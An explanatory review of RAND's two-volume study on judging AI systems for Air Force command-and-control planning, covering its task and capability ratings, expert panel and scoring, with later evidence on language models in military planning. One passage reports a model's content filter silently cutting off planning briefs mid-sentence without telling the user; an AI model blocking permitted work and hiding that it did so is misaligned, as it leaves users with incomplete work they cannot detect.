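# RAND Project AIR FORCE's study of machine learning-assisted command and control

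## What the Air Force asked and how the study answered

*Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (2021) is a two-volume study by Matthew Walsh, Lance Menthe and seven colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit American research organization. It offers the US Air Force a method for deciding whether an artificial intelligence (AI) system suits a particular military command task, and for testing the finished system.

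In 2019, the Air Force Research Laboratory's Information Directorate asked RAND to study where the Air Force could use AI to plan and direct its operations. RAND did the research in Project AIR FORCE, its division that serves as the Department of the Air Force's federally funded research and development center for studies and analyses. Such centers work for one part of the government under long-term contract, and this one also serves the Space Force. The team shared its results with the department on March 11, 2020, and issued a draft report for review a month later. RAND published the report in two volumes in 2021, the first on July 15. The first volume contains the findings and recommendations, and the second contains the technical analysis, including case studies of air attack planning, sensor management and the rescue of missing personnel.

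Because of the gap between research and publication, the study describes AI as it stood in 2019 and early 2020. The newest milestones in its survey are from 2019, among them a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. The study's title is narrower than its contents. Walsh and colleagues treat machine learning as the part of AI in which a machine learns a task from data or a simulated environment, without first receiving explicit instructions. Their method applies equally to automated planners, mathematical optimization and systems that combine several techniques.

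### How the Air Force plans a day of flying

In command and control (C2), a commander directs assigned forces by planning, coordinating and monitoring what they do. The Air Force does this work mainly in the Air Operations Center (AOC), the headquarters that plans and directs air operations in a theater. Another Project AIR FORCE study, *Joint All-Domain Command and Control for Modern Warfare* (Lingel, Hagen and colleagues, 2020), listed 13 operations centers. Seven were regional, such as the one at Ramstein in Germany, which covers Europe and most of Africa. The other six each had a specialty, such as air transport, special operations or cyber operations.

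An AOC works to a nominal 72-hour air tasking cycle. Its strategy division first sets the objectives and guidance for a particular day. Planners then develop targets, match weapons and aircraft to them, and produce the air tasking order, which assigns missions to units. Wings and squadrons receive the plan more than ten hours before execution so they can work out the tactical details. A combat operations division oversees the flying, and the staff assesses the results. A new cycle starts every day, so the center is always carrying out one day's order while it plans the next two.

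The study's main worked example is the master air attack plan (MAAP), the daily plan that assigns aircraft and tankers to missions. It comes in the middle of this process. Planners start from the commander's guidance and a ranked list of targets, and separate cells plan different types of missions. The cells sit together because their choices affect one another. For example, a tanker that refuels one group of aircraft may not be available for another.

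Much of this was manual when RAND studied it. Lingel and colleagues described more than 40 applications joined by thousands of interfaces and spread over three to ten networks. The two that the Air Force had installed at the most duty positions were a chat program and ordinary office products. Neither had an interface with any other AOC application, so staff were planning in tools that could not pass their data on.

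### Three horizons of need

Walsh and colleagues sort the Air Force's possible uses of AI into immediate, midterm and far-term needs.

The immediate need is to relieve the staff of manual work. As evidence, the team sorted the more than 700 requirements for the center's systems in the AOC's technical requirements document into two groups. The first group involves changing an information object, such as drawing up a MAAP from the commander's guidance. The second involves only storing or handling one, such as publishing the air tasking order and sending it to units. The first group made up 44 percent of the total, or more than 300 requirements, and appeared throughout the tasking cycle. The team considered these more likely candidates for AI because meeting them requires reasoning about inputs to reach a decision.

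The 44 percent is best read as the share of tasks worth examining further, because a task can require some reasoning and still need only conventional software. Lingel and colleagues note that simple automation may be enough in many cases. The document was a Lockheed Martin draft from November 2009, already ten years old when the study began.

The Air Force had tried to automate more of the AOC before. A modernization program called AOC 10.2 was to deliver "automated airspace deconfliction" and software decision aids, but it was canceled in 2016. Kessel Run, an in-house Air Force software organization, then took over much of the modernization. Walsh and colleagues saw its new applications as a way to introduce AI. Lingel and colleagues were less optimistic because Kessel Run had digitized only a small fraction of the AOC's workflows, and its applications did not store the structured data that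 a learning system would need.

The midterm need is to plan faster than the tasking cycle allows. In Operation Desert Storm, the 1991 campaign against Iraq, 20 to 40 percent of sorties changed between conception and execution. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, most of the bombing was against targets that planners had not chosen three days earlier. Close air support and kill-box interdiction (attacks on targets that aircraft find within a designated area) accounted for 79 percent of the aim points struck, and dynamic and time-sensitive targeting accounted for another 4 percent.

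American staffs coped with this by replanning by hand. Walsh and colleagues doubt that they could do so against an opponent of similar strength, with scarce resources and no assurance of controlling the air. Lingel and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a 72-hour cycle is of little use because the adversary can reach its objectives in 60 hours. AI might shorten the cycle, prepare for more contingencies in advance, or generate new plans during operations. The wartime figures are good evidence that plans change faster than the cycle can keep up, but they do not show whether an AI system would replan well, so the study needs a method for judging particular systems.

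The far-term need is to spread planning over many sites. An AOC concentrates a theater's most qualified air planners in one place. Lingel and colleagues point out that the centers in Hawaii and at Ramstein, which would direct air operations against China or Russia, occupy unhardened buildings above ground. A distributed headquarters would be harder to destroy, but it would have to keep working when it loses communications or a site. Walsh and colleagues suggest that AI could decide which messages go first over a limited link and keep plans consistent between sites that intermittently lose contact. It could also let smaller and less experienced staffs finish planning tasks that now take a full center.

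### Joint all-domain command and control

Both of the later needs grow with joint all-domain command and control (JADC2), the US military's plan to link sensors, commanders and forces across all services and across air, land, sea, space and cyberspace. Walsh and colleagues expect JADC2 to increase the need for AI for two reasons. A commander who can use jamming, a cyber operation or an Army rocket as well as an air strike has many more combinations to consider, and the parts of each combination need coordinating. JADC2 also spreads the work across more locations and functions, which makes it harder to keep everyone on the same plan. This argument about workload is reasonable, but Walsh and colleagues concede that JADC2's operational needs were still ill defined, and they could not say in any detail which tasks AI would take on.

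That question was closer to what Lingel and colleagues were asked to study. Air Combat Command, which organizes and equips the service's combat air forces, commissioned their study in 2019, and Walsh and Eric Hastings co-authored both studies. The team first searched the AOC's existing processes for tasks that AI might do. It found opportunities scattered throughout, but judged that this approach tied it to a way of working that was itself the problem. It then worked out what C2 would be needed for three imagined missions about ten years ahead: suppressing enemy air defenses, evacuating civilians after a nuclear accident, and conducting surveillance with hundreds of small drones.

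In the air defense case, a modern surface-to-air missile battery can switch on its radar, fire, pack up and start to move within five to 30 minutes. In the team's proposed sequence, sensors from several domains detect the battery and a human decides whether to commit resources against it. Software then recommends a course of action, finds the jammers, decoys and weapons that could carry it out, and picks those whose diversion would disrupt other missions least. It also drafts the tasking messages and helps assess the result. The team found seven opportunities for automation in this mission. Automated airspace clearance was the only tool shared by all three missions, though several others served two.

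Lingel and colleagues mostly recommend groundwork: using wargames to settle the Air Force's multidomain concepts, setting a data policy under which operations centers save and tag their data, and comparing alternative C2 structures. They want the structure, data and algorithms to advance together under one strategy. They conclude that automation is probably necessary for large multidomain operations but not sufficient. Air planners may be working on tomorrow's missions while cyber forces spend weeks or even years gaining access to a network, and a theater commander often lacks the authority to use cyber or space capabilities. A related RAND paper, *Developing a Concept of Operations for Joint All-Domain Command and Control* (2021), also puts data first, arguing that little progress with AI is possible without information that is tagged, secure and accessible.

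Lingel and colleagues start from a mission and ask what tools and institutions it would need. The 2021 study by Walsh and colleagues has a smaller unit of analysis and uses numerical ratings to assess how well one candidate system matches one task. Lingel and colleagues also think AI's victories at poker and StarCraft suggest that similar systems could handle certain real-time military decisions. Walsh and colleagues consider such victories weak evidence because games are so unlike C2, and much of their method specifies how the two differ.

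JADC2 has since received funding, and in 2023 the Defense Department renamed it CJADC2, adding "Combined" to reflect work with allies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, found in *Defense Command and Control* (2025) that the department still had no framework to guide investment or track progress, although an October 2024 capabilities document had defined 12 functions that CJADC2 systems should perform. A senior Air Force official told GAO that people now largely saw the early slogan of connecting every sensor to every shooter as unrealistic. The department fully accepted two of GAO's three recommendations and partly accepted the third, and GAO lists all three as open.

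The department is consolidating on one product, Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines thousands of data streams for military planners. In March 2026 it became a program of record, which gives it an established place in the budget. The fiscal 2027 budget request includes more than $1.5 billion to widen access, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD wants more than $2B in fiscal 2027* (2026). The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, as Croxton (2026) reported in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*. By September more than 100,000 personnel were using it, according to an official cited by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

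### Four obstacles and a five-step method

The Defense Department has paid for AI research since the 1950s, yet Walsh and colleagues found that few AI systems had moved into military use. They name four main obstacles.

- Fit with operational needs is hard to judge. It takes deep knowledge of both computer science and military operations, the Air Force has little AI expertise of its own, and the sensitivity of operational planning makes the assessment harder still.
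- Technology gaps remain because commercial demand differs from military demand. Many military problems lack large sets of labeled data and fast, realistic simulators, and their consequences call for stronger assurance that a system will work.
- Existing systems are difficult to connect to. The AOC contains more than 50 off-the-shelf technologies and third-party applications, with proprietary interfaces that change often, and this patchwork contributed to the end of AOC 10.2.
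- Emerging systems are moving targets. AI in the AOC must eventually work with space and cyber planning cells, other services' networks and tactical platforms, all of which keep changing their technical designs.

The study mainly addresses fit. Its analysis of C2 tasks also helps identify technology gaps, and its test measures touch on integration with other systems. A footnote describes the operational, doctrinal and organizational issues around military AI as important but outside the study's scope. That exclusion is large, because the problems GAO found in 2025 included overly restrictive classification, incompatible data standards and services that put their own programs ahead of joint ones. An AI system could match a planning task very well and still go unused because the AOC has no right to see the data the system needs.

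Within those limits, the method has five steps. Walsh and colleagues want analysts to make their value judgments openly, before anyone has spent money on building a system, and they do not present the method as an exact science.

1. The analyst rates the command task on ten problem characteristics, such as scarce data or high stakes.
2. The analyst rates each candidate AI system on eight solution capabilities, such as robustness or explainability, and discards any that are plainly a poor fit.
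3. The analyst compares the two sets of ratings and concludes that the system does not apply to the task, would apply if developers closed a particular gap, or applies as it stands.
4. The analyst chooses measures of whether the system works as specified, whether it improves the mission, and whether the Air Force can deploy and support it.
5. Developers build the most promising candidates, and evaluators test them against those measures.

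## Rating the command task and the AI system

The ratings in the method's first two steps run from 0 (not present) to 4 (present to a large extent). The third step combines them using an expert panel's judgments, so a mistaken rating carries through to the final comparison.

### Ten things that make a task hard

Walsh and colleagues drew their ten problem characteristics from earlier lists in planning theory and computer science, starting with Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber's 1973 account of "wicked" planning problems. A higher rating means a harder task, so a task with little data gets a high rating for data availability. The table shows the study's ratings for chess and for sensor management aboard a radar aircraft, along with averages for ten games and ten command processes.

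| Characteristic | What the analyst asks | Chess | Sensor management | Games (average) | Command processes (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operational tempo | How quickly must people plan, replan and act? | 3 | 3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
| Rate of environment change | How soon do past tactics and learning go out of date? | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2.3 |
| Problem complexity | How many situations and actions are possible? | 2 | 2 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
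| Reducibility | How hard is it to split the task into simpler parts? | 3 | 2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Data availability | How scarce or unrepresentative are the data for training and testing? | 0 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Environmental clutter | How far do other signals obscure the important ones? | 0 | 3 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| Stochasticity of outcomes | How unpredictable are an action's immediate effects? | 0 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
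| Clarity of goals | How unclear is the value of each outcome? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Incompleteness of information | How much about the environment and the adversary is unknown? | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 2.6 |
| Operational risks and benefits | How much is there to lose or gain? | 0 | 3 | 0.1 | 2.8 |

Each characteristic has its own scale, with a definition and an example for every rating. The scale for operational tempo is:

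| Rating | Time available to respond | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weeks or longer | Planning resupply missions that fly every two weeks |
| 1 | Days | Producing an air tasking order |
| 2 | Hours | Planning a rescue mission |
| 3 | Minutes | Coordinating a defense against aircraft or missiles |
| 4 | Seconds or less | Maneuvering an aircraft against an adversary |

In sensor management, an air battle manager aboard an Airborne Warning and Control System (AWACS) aircraft controls its sensors to detect, track and identify other aircraft. The task has the same ratings as chess for tempo and complexity. The radar's delay limits how fast the crew can respond, and they must match several returns before identifying a track. Chess has about 10^50 reachable positions but only a limited number of moves from each, while the crew must deal with many aircraft and choose among radar modes and directions.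 Chess is harder to divide because one strategy has to cover the whole board, whereas the crew can partly separate choosing radar modes, interpreting returns and tracking aircraft.

The other seven characteristics are absent from chess. Its rules never change, both players see every piece, and a computer can play a virtually unlimited number of practice games. The aircraft's crew may face frequent changes in the weather, the enemy's forces and the rules of engagement. Adversaries add stealth and jamming to the natural clutter, and poor performance is likely to result in the loss of lives and aircraft. Data availability gets a middling 2 because the Air Force records vast amounts of data during missions but is less able to simulate an enemy's electronic warfare. The two ratings of 1 reflect that sensors malfunction only occasionally and that the crew can measure fairly well whether it has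 achieved its goal of a clear picture of the air.

### Games and command processes

The wider comparison covered eight games, from tic-tac-toe to StarCraft II, and two simulated control tasks that AI researchers use as test beds. Walsh and colleagues called all ten "games" and compared them with ten Army, Navy and Air Force processes, including the MAAP, the planning of Tomahawk cruise missile strikes and nuclear retargeting. Across the games, 30 percent of the characteristics were rated above 0, compared with 93 percent across the command processes. The median game had 2.5 of the ten characteristics, and the median command process had 9.

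This count treats a characteristic as present even if it is rated only 1, but the gap remains under a stricter threshold. Ratings of 2 or more make up 28 percent of the total for games and 70 percent for command processes. The easy games don't explain the difference either. Bridge has the most characteristics of any game, with six, while the command process with the fewest, locating missing personnel, has eight.

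Walsh and colleagues write that tempo was the only characteristic with a higher average in games, but in their ratings problem complexity was also very slightly higher in games, at 1.9 against 1.8. They attribute the near tie to planners being able to ignore some details. A Tomahawk flies through continuous space, for example, but its planner only has to set waypoints.

Games and command tasks differ most in data and risk. A game can serve as its own simulator, whereas personnel recovery has no simulator and only dozens of past cases. The Army does not routinely record the outputs of its standard decisionmaking process. Some command tasks do have simulators, but exploring every possibility with them can take too much computing, and models of physics are more mature than models of adversary behavior.

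The study recommends starting with processes that have fewer characteristics, or giving AI only the suitable subtasks of a larger process. All ten processes have at least eight characteristics, so the strength of the ratings is more useful than the count for choosing among them. Tomahawk planning has nine characteristics, but only four reach a rating of 2, compared with nine for nuclear retargeting. The advice about subtasks applies more widely. In sensor management, a system might select radar modes and leave identification to the crew.

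### Eight capabilities and ten AI systems

The eight solution capabilities in the second step are:

- **Computational efficiency:** how slowly the system's need for time and memory grows with the size of the problem.
- **Data efficiency:** how little training data it needs to produce acceptable results.
- **Soundness:** whether it returns only valid answers, such as plans that units can carry out.
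- **Optimality:** how close its answers come to the best possible one.
- **Robustness:** whether it gives reasonable outputs, or fails gracefully, in unforeseen conditions.
- **Learning:** whether it improves with training or experience.
- **Explainability:** whether an expert can understand why it produced a particular output.
- **Assuredness:** whether an expert can establish that it works as intended.

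Some of these properties seem similar, but it is possible to have one without another. A sound air plan may be flyable and still waste half the aircraft. A sound system may lack robustness if it answers every well-formed question correctly but gives a plausible wrong answer to a garbled one.

Walsh and colleagues rated ten systems, four of which learn. Deep Q-Learning learns the value of actions by trial and error. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learns by playing against itself. A recurrent neural network uses its earlier outputs as new inputs, and instance-based learning retrieves similar past experiences from memory.

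Six of the AI systems do not learn. Iterated-width planning searches for new situations, and alpha-beta pruning is a classic method for searching chess moves. A mixed-integer program (MIP) searches for the best plan under a set of constraints. The greedy heuristic is a simple rule that schedules missions in order of priority until resources run out. An influence network estimates the probable effects of actions, and a genetic algorithm repeatedly combines the best candidate solutions.

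| System | Comp. efficiency | Data efficiency | Soundness | Optimality | Robustness | Learning | Explainability | Assuredness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Q-Learning | 4 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| AlphaZero | 3 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Instance-based learning | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Recurrent neural network | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average, learning** | **3.3** | **0.8** | **1.8** | **2.5** | **0.8** | **3.0** | **0.5** | **0** |
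| Iterated-width planning | 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Alpha-beta pruning | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| MIP | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Greedy heuristic | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Influence network | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Genetic algorithm | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Average, non-learning** | **1.8** | **3.7** | **3.8** | **2.7** | **2.0** | **0** | **2.8** | **3.3** |

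The learning systems averaged 0 for assuredness and 0.8 for data efficiency, compared with 3.3 and 3.7 for the others. They were also much harder to explain. Volume 1 gives their average for explainability as -0.8, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 0; the individual ratings average 0.5. The two groups' averages for robustness, 0.8 and 2.0, differ widely for this scale, although the text describes them as similar.

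Apart from learning itself, the learning systems' one clear advantage is computational efficiency, and even that depends on the task. Deep Q-Learning's efficiency score of 4 applies to reactive tasks, in which the trained network simply matches a situation to a response. In Volume 2, Walsh and colleagues give it only a 1 for planning. Using that score instead would lower the group's average from 3.3 to 2.5.

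RAND's comparison of Deep Q-Learning with iterated-width planning explains much of the pattern. Both methods can play Atari video games and have matched highly skilled humans. Deep Q-Learning starts without a model of the game. It tries actions, observes the results, and trains a neural network to estimate the value, or "Q", of each available action. Iterated-width planning does no training. It searches ahead in a simulator and explores a branch only if it contains a feature, or combination of features, that is new to the search.

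Deep Q-Learning often needs enormous amounts of data. It can suggest moves that are not available, and in an unfamiliar situation it may recommend nonsensical actions. People find it hard to interpret what the network has learned, and testers cannot try every input. The planner, by contrast, records its search, so an analyst can reconstruct how it reached a recommendation. The planner is valid if its simulator is, and it can sometimes flag a situation the simulator cannot handle and ask for human advice.

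The planner's high ratings therefore depend on an accurate simulator, which many command tasks lack. Its 4 for data efficiency is correct by definition, because it needs no training data, but the rating doesn't include the work of building the simulator. For personnel recovery, that work might be the hardest part of the project.

### How reliable are the ratings?

A single officer with at least two years' experience in the role rated each command process and gave reasons for the ratings. Walsh and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure agreement between these raters. Two members of the research team rated each game, and their ratings never differed by more than one point. For each AI system, the team interviewed one RAND researcher who knew it well.

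The MAAP's tempo rating illustrates the uncertainty. The officer who rated the MAAP gave it a 2, meaning that responses are due within hours. But the scale's example of a 1 is the planning cycle that produces an air tasking order, and the MAAP is part of that cycle, so a second officer could reasonably have chosen 1.

Recent evidence suggests that such disagreements are common among military planners. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) had four qualified planners make the same 190 pass-or-fail judgments about whether AI-written planning briefs met specific requirements. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and they split two against two on 26 items. Rating the difficulty of a job is a different exercise, so the figure does not apply directly, but it is a good reason to use several raters. Errors of one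 point would not overturn the comparison with games, but they could easily change the choice between two similar AI systems.

Another problem with the computational efficiency ratings is that several do not fit the scale. A 0 means that time or memory grows exponentially with the size of the problem. In the study's example, a program takes 8 seconds to plan for two tankers, 54 for four and 2,000 for eight. Ratings of 1, 2 and 3 mean polynomial, linear and logarithmic growth, and a 4 means no growth.

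Walsh and colleagues describe the run time of the mixed-integer program (MIP) as polynomial but rate it 0. The mistake is probably in the description, since no known method solves every MIP in polynomial time. They describe the greedy heuristic's run time as linear or less but rate it 4, which implies that it could schedule a thousand missions as quickly as ten. A 2 would be more accurate. They rate alpha-beta pruning 3, for logarithmic growth, but describe its growth as polynomial in the explanation beside the rating. Correcting the first two entries would cut the heuristic's lead over the MIP from four points to one or two, and the study's scoring of the master air attack plan (MAAP) depends partly on that lead.

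### Where large language models fit

None of the ten systems was a large language model, a neural network that learns from vast amounts of text and can write, answer questions and draft plans. The US military has since begun to use such models for planning. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) lists several programs, including Thunderforge, a language-model platform that the Indo-Pacific and European commands piloted for wargaming and developing courses of action. A language model would have a different profile from the four learning systems in RAND's sample.

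Data efficiency would change most. Developers need enormous amounts of text to train a language model, but a military staff can then apply it to a new task with little or no further training. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested this on mission analysis, the stage at which a staff defines the problem before proposing solutions. They gave 20 models invented crises, each described in ten to twelve documents, and graded the resulting briefs against requirements written by experts. The best model got 62 percent of the items right. For a staff with few past cases to learn from, a rating of 3 or 4 for data efficiency would be reasonable, compared with 0 for AlphaZero, although scarce data would still make the system hard to test.

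Language models also plan much better than they did when RAND studied AI. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested language models and conventional planners on 360 new planning problems, such as stacking blocks and routing trucks. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, solved none. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planner in the test solved 234.

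Despite these results, a language model is not sound, because it can still return an invalid plan. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through a separate validator and discarded those that failed. The same method could make a military planning tool sound, but only where someone has written the rules in a form that software can check. Other evidence on AI planning tools is mixed. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some attack plans from an Air Force trial would not have worked. In a later trial, the best tools produced plans that were 97 percent viable, compared with 48 percent for human staff (Breaking Defense, 2026).

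Optimality would remain a weakness. Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan, and they note that conventional planners are still far better at finding the shortest one. RAND's scale for computational efficiency would not capture another drawback, because it measures how the required computation grows, not how much is needed to begin with. The conventional planners ran on a single processor core and often finished in seconds, whereas the language models needed large clusters of specialized chips. A small headquarters with poor communications might not have access to such a cluster.

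The evidence supports a higher robustness rating than Deep Q-Learning's 0, but not a 4. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every meaningful name in the problems with random characters, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231, while OpenAI's GPT-5 fell from 205 to 152. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. The top five answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but averaged only 85.8 percent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. The test exaggerates everyday failure rates because each set of variants was built from a question that at least one model had already gotten wrong. For a command staff, the drop matters more than the exact percentage, because a tool that passes a test once may fail it later. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent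 of the wrong answers, which is a particular concern for tasks that involve maps or imagery.

Explainability might rise to 1 or 2 because language models can describe their reasoning in plain words. From reading these descriptions, Corrêa and colleagues learned that Gemini often recognized a familiar puzzle even after they had scrambled the names. However, a readable explanation may not accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

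Assuredness would stay close to 0. In the mission analysis test, the briefs entirely left out about 60 percent of the requirements they failed to meet, and omissions are hard to notice in a fluent brief. Across all the models, the briefs met 58 percent of the requirements stated directly in a single document, but only 33 percent of those that required inference. Every model also averaged three to five errors per brief from a list the experts had drawn up in advance, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. Having the models reason for longer made little difference.

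Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues did not have human staffs write briefs for comparison, so their results cannot show whether the models do worse than people. They found one kind of failure that a human staff would be unlikely to produce. The content filter on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 cut off every brief the model wrote for one of the ten crises, and four out of five for another, mid-sentence and without telling the user.

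## Scoring how well a system fits a task

The third step compares the two sets of ratings. To do this, an analyst must know which capabilities matter for which difficulties. For example, a task with scarce data obviously calls for a system that needs little data, but it is less obvious whether the system must also be explainable. Walsh and colleagues found no agreed answers in the research literature, so they asked a panel of AI experts.

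### The expert panel

The team used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions more than once and see one another's answers in between. A panel of 49 experienced AI researchers met online in November and December 2019. Twenty came from federally funded research centers, 12 from government laboratories, six from active military service, six from universities and five from industry. About two-thirds knew C2 well, and Walsh and colleagues considered the questions general enough for the others to answer too.

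In the first round, the experts rated how important each capability was for a task with each characteristic, from 1 (not important) to 9 (extremely important). They did this for all 80 pairs of a characteristic and a capability, and explained their ratings. In the second round, they saw how the others had answered and why, and debated the results on a moderated discussion board. In the third, they could revise their ratings. Thirty-eight people took part in the second round and 25 in the third.

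The team classed a pair as extremely important if its median rating was above 6.5. Thirty-six pairs met this threshold, and the score uses these as its critical pairs.

| Task characteristic | Capabilities it makes critical |
|---|---|
| Operational tempo | Computational efficiency, soundness, robustness, assuredness |
| Rate of environment change | Computational efficiency, data efficiency, robustness, learning |
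| Problem complexity | Computational efficiency, data efficiency, robustness, learning, explainability, assuredness |
| Reducibility | Assuredness |
| Data availability | Data efficiency, robustness, learning, assuredness |
| Environmental clutter | Robustness, learning, assuredness |
| Stochasticity of outcomes | Robustness, assuredness |
| Clarity of goals | Robustness, learning, explainability |
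| Incompleteness of information | Data efficiency, robustness, learning, explainability |
| Operational risks and benefits | Soundness, optimality, robustness, explainability, assuredness |

Robustness is critical for nine of the ten characteristics and assuredness for seven. Optimality is critical for only one, operational risks and benefits.

The experts wanted robustness in noisy environments because a system will receive inputs that no one anticipated, and assuredness in high-stakes tasks because mistakes do the most harm there. They thought optimality meant little when goals are unclear, and that there may be no time to find the best answer in a fast-moving task.

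Some of the low ratings for optimality reflect doubts about whether it is possible rather than whether it would be useful. For complex tasks, 22 experts rated it low because they thought real systems probably could not achieve it. As a result, a system that comes close to the best possible plan gets little credit for doing so.

The experts split over whether a complex task calls for a system that learns. Some considered learning essential because programmers could not write a solution to such a task by hand. Others expected learning to be harder on larger problems and the results to be harder to audit. Walsh and colleagues report that the group rated this pairing of complexity and learning only moderately important, but they mark it as critical in their scoring tables. The comments come from the first round, and the median may have risen afterward. The discrepancy does not affect the MAAP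 scores below because neither planner learns.

By the team's measure, the experts disagreed on eight pairs after the first round and three after the last. Walsh and colleagues interpret this as growing consensus. However, nearly half the panel had left by then, and disagreement could also have fallen because dissenters dropped out.

The measure is also lenient. It counts the experts as disagreeing only if the gap between the 30th and 70th percentiles of their ratings exceeds a limit, which is 2.35 plus 1.5 times the distance between the median and the middle of the scale. For a pair with a median of 7, the limit is 5.35 points, so about 30 percent of the experts would have to rate the pair 3 or lower and a similar share would have to rate it 8 or 9.

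Most participants worked in military settings, and Walsh and colleagues caution that the results apply best to military uses of AI. That suits the study's purpose, but a panel of AI researchers may want different things from a planning tool than the staff who would use it.

### Scoring the air attack plan

For each critical pair, the analyst multiplies the task's rating for the characteristic by the system's rating for the capability. The suitability score is the sum of these products:

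**Suitability score = Σ (characteristic rating × capability rating), over the 36 critical pairs**

A quicker way to get the same total is to weight each capability by the sum of the task's ratings for the characteristics that require it. For example, three characteristics require computational efficiency: operational tempo, rate of environment change and problem complexity. The MAAP is rated 2 on each, so computational efficiency has a weight of 6. The score is the sum of each capability's weight multiplied by the system's rating for that capability.

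The table applies this to the mixed-integer program (MIP), the greedy heuristic and a hybrid of the two. Each cell shows the points earned, with the system's rating in parentheses.

| Capability | Weight for the MAAP | MIP | Greedy heuristic | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computational efficiency | 6 | 0 (0) | 24 (4) | 24 (4) |
| Data efficiency | 9 | 36 (4) | 36 (4) | 36 (4) |
| Soundness | 5 | 20 (4) | 20 (4) | 20 (4) |
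| Optimality | 3 | 12 (4) | 3 (1) | 12 (4) |
| Robustness | 16 | 32 (2) | 32 (2) | 32 (2) |
| Learning | 11 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
| Explainability | 8 | 24 (3) | 32 (4) | 24 (3) |
| Assuredness | 13 | 52 (4) | 52 (4) | 52 (4) |
| **Total** | **71** | **176** | **199** | **200** |

A system with a 4 for every capability would score 284. The heuristic scores 23 points higher than the MIP. It scores 24 points higher for computational efficiency and 8 higher for explainability, but 9 lower for optimality.

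The heuristic's 4 for computational efficiency is too generous. Correcting it to a 2 would lower the heuristic's score to 187 and its lead over the MIP to 11 points. If the MIP's rating were also raised to 1, as the study's description of its run time implies, the lead would be five points. One rating point is worth 16 points for robustness and 13 for assuredness, so a one-point error in either rating could then reverse the order.

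In the hybrid, the heuristic produces a first plan and the MIP improves it for as long as time allows. Walsh and colleagues give only the hybrid's total score, 200. The hybrid's ratings in the table are the simplest combination that produces this total. They use the heuristic's rating for computational efficiency and the MIP's ratings for optimality and explainability.

They conclude that the hybrid is more suitable than either of its parts, but its one-point lead over the heuristic is too small to support that conclusion. The lead also depends on giving the hybrid full credit for both speed and optimality, although the heuristic produces the quick plan and the near-optimal plan arrives much later. If the hybrid were given a 3 for computational efficiency, it would score 194, less than the heuristic. A better argument for the hybrid is that the staff get the heuristic's plan right away and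 lose little by letting the MIP look for a better one.

Walsh and colleagues also used the score for personnel recovery. Human planners alone scored 138, while planners working with an influence network scored 192. They attribute the difference to computational efficiency, soundness, optimality and robustness. But both options have the same robustness rating, and 30 of the 54 points come from assuredness, which their explanation omits.

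The study gives the assisted team the same eight ratings it gives influence networks in general, including a 4 for assuredness. The 4 is generous, because the system's results depend on probabilities that experts have to estimate. The study gives the human planners a 0 for learning, although people plainly improve with experience.

### The odd result for chess

Alpha-beta pruning scores 85 for chess, while AlphaZero, which plays better, scores 33. AlphaZero gets no credit for its stronger play because none of the three characteristics present in chess (operational tempo, problem complexity and low reducibility) calls for optimality. They all call for assuredness, which earns alpha-beta pruning 32 points and AlphaZero none.

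Walsh and colleagues consider the objection that the stakes in chess should count as high, because researchers who build chess programs care above all about winning. Raising the rating for operational risks and benefits from 0 to 4 makes optimality matter, but it also adds weight to soundness, robustness, explainability and assuredness. Alpha-beta pruning's lead over AlphaZero then widens, with scores of 149 and 61. Even if AlphaZero gets a perfect 4 for optimality and alpha-beta pruning only a 1, alpha-beta pruning still leads by 145 to 65.

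They reply that AlphaZero has proved its superiority only in the "rarefied context of game play", while the score is meant for choosing AI systems for real-world use. This is a fair point about priorities, since a commander may reasonably prefer a weaker planner whose workings experts can check. But everyone already knew that AlphaZero played chess better, and the other system still scored higher. A high score is therefore evidence that a system has the properties the panel wanted, but only weak evidence that it will do the job well.

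### Where the score can mislead

More seriously, no failing can disqualify a system. Suppose the greedy heuristic scored 0 for soundness, meaning it offered no assurance that aircraft could fly its plans. It would lose 20 points and still outscore the MIP, 179 to 176. Soundness has a weight of only 5 out of 71 for the MAAP because two characteristics call for it.

In Walsh and colleagues' method, analysts discard plainly poor fits before scoring, and they can conclude that a system would apply only if developers closed a particular gap. However, the study sets no minimum rating for any capability and does not link the scores to the three conclusions an analyst can reach. Requiring a minimum rating for soundness would be a simple improvement.

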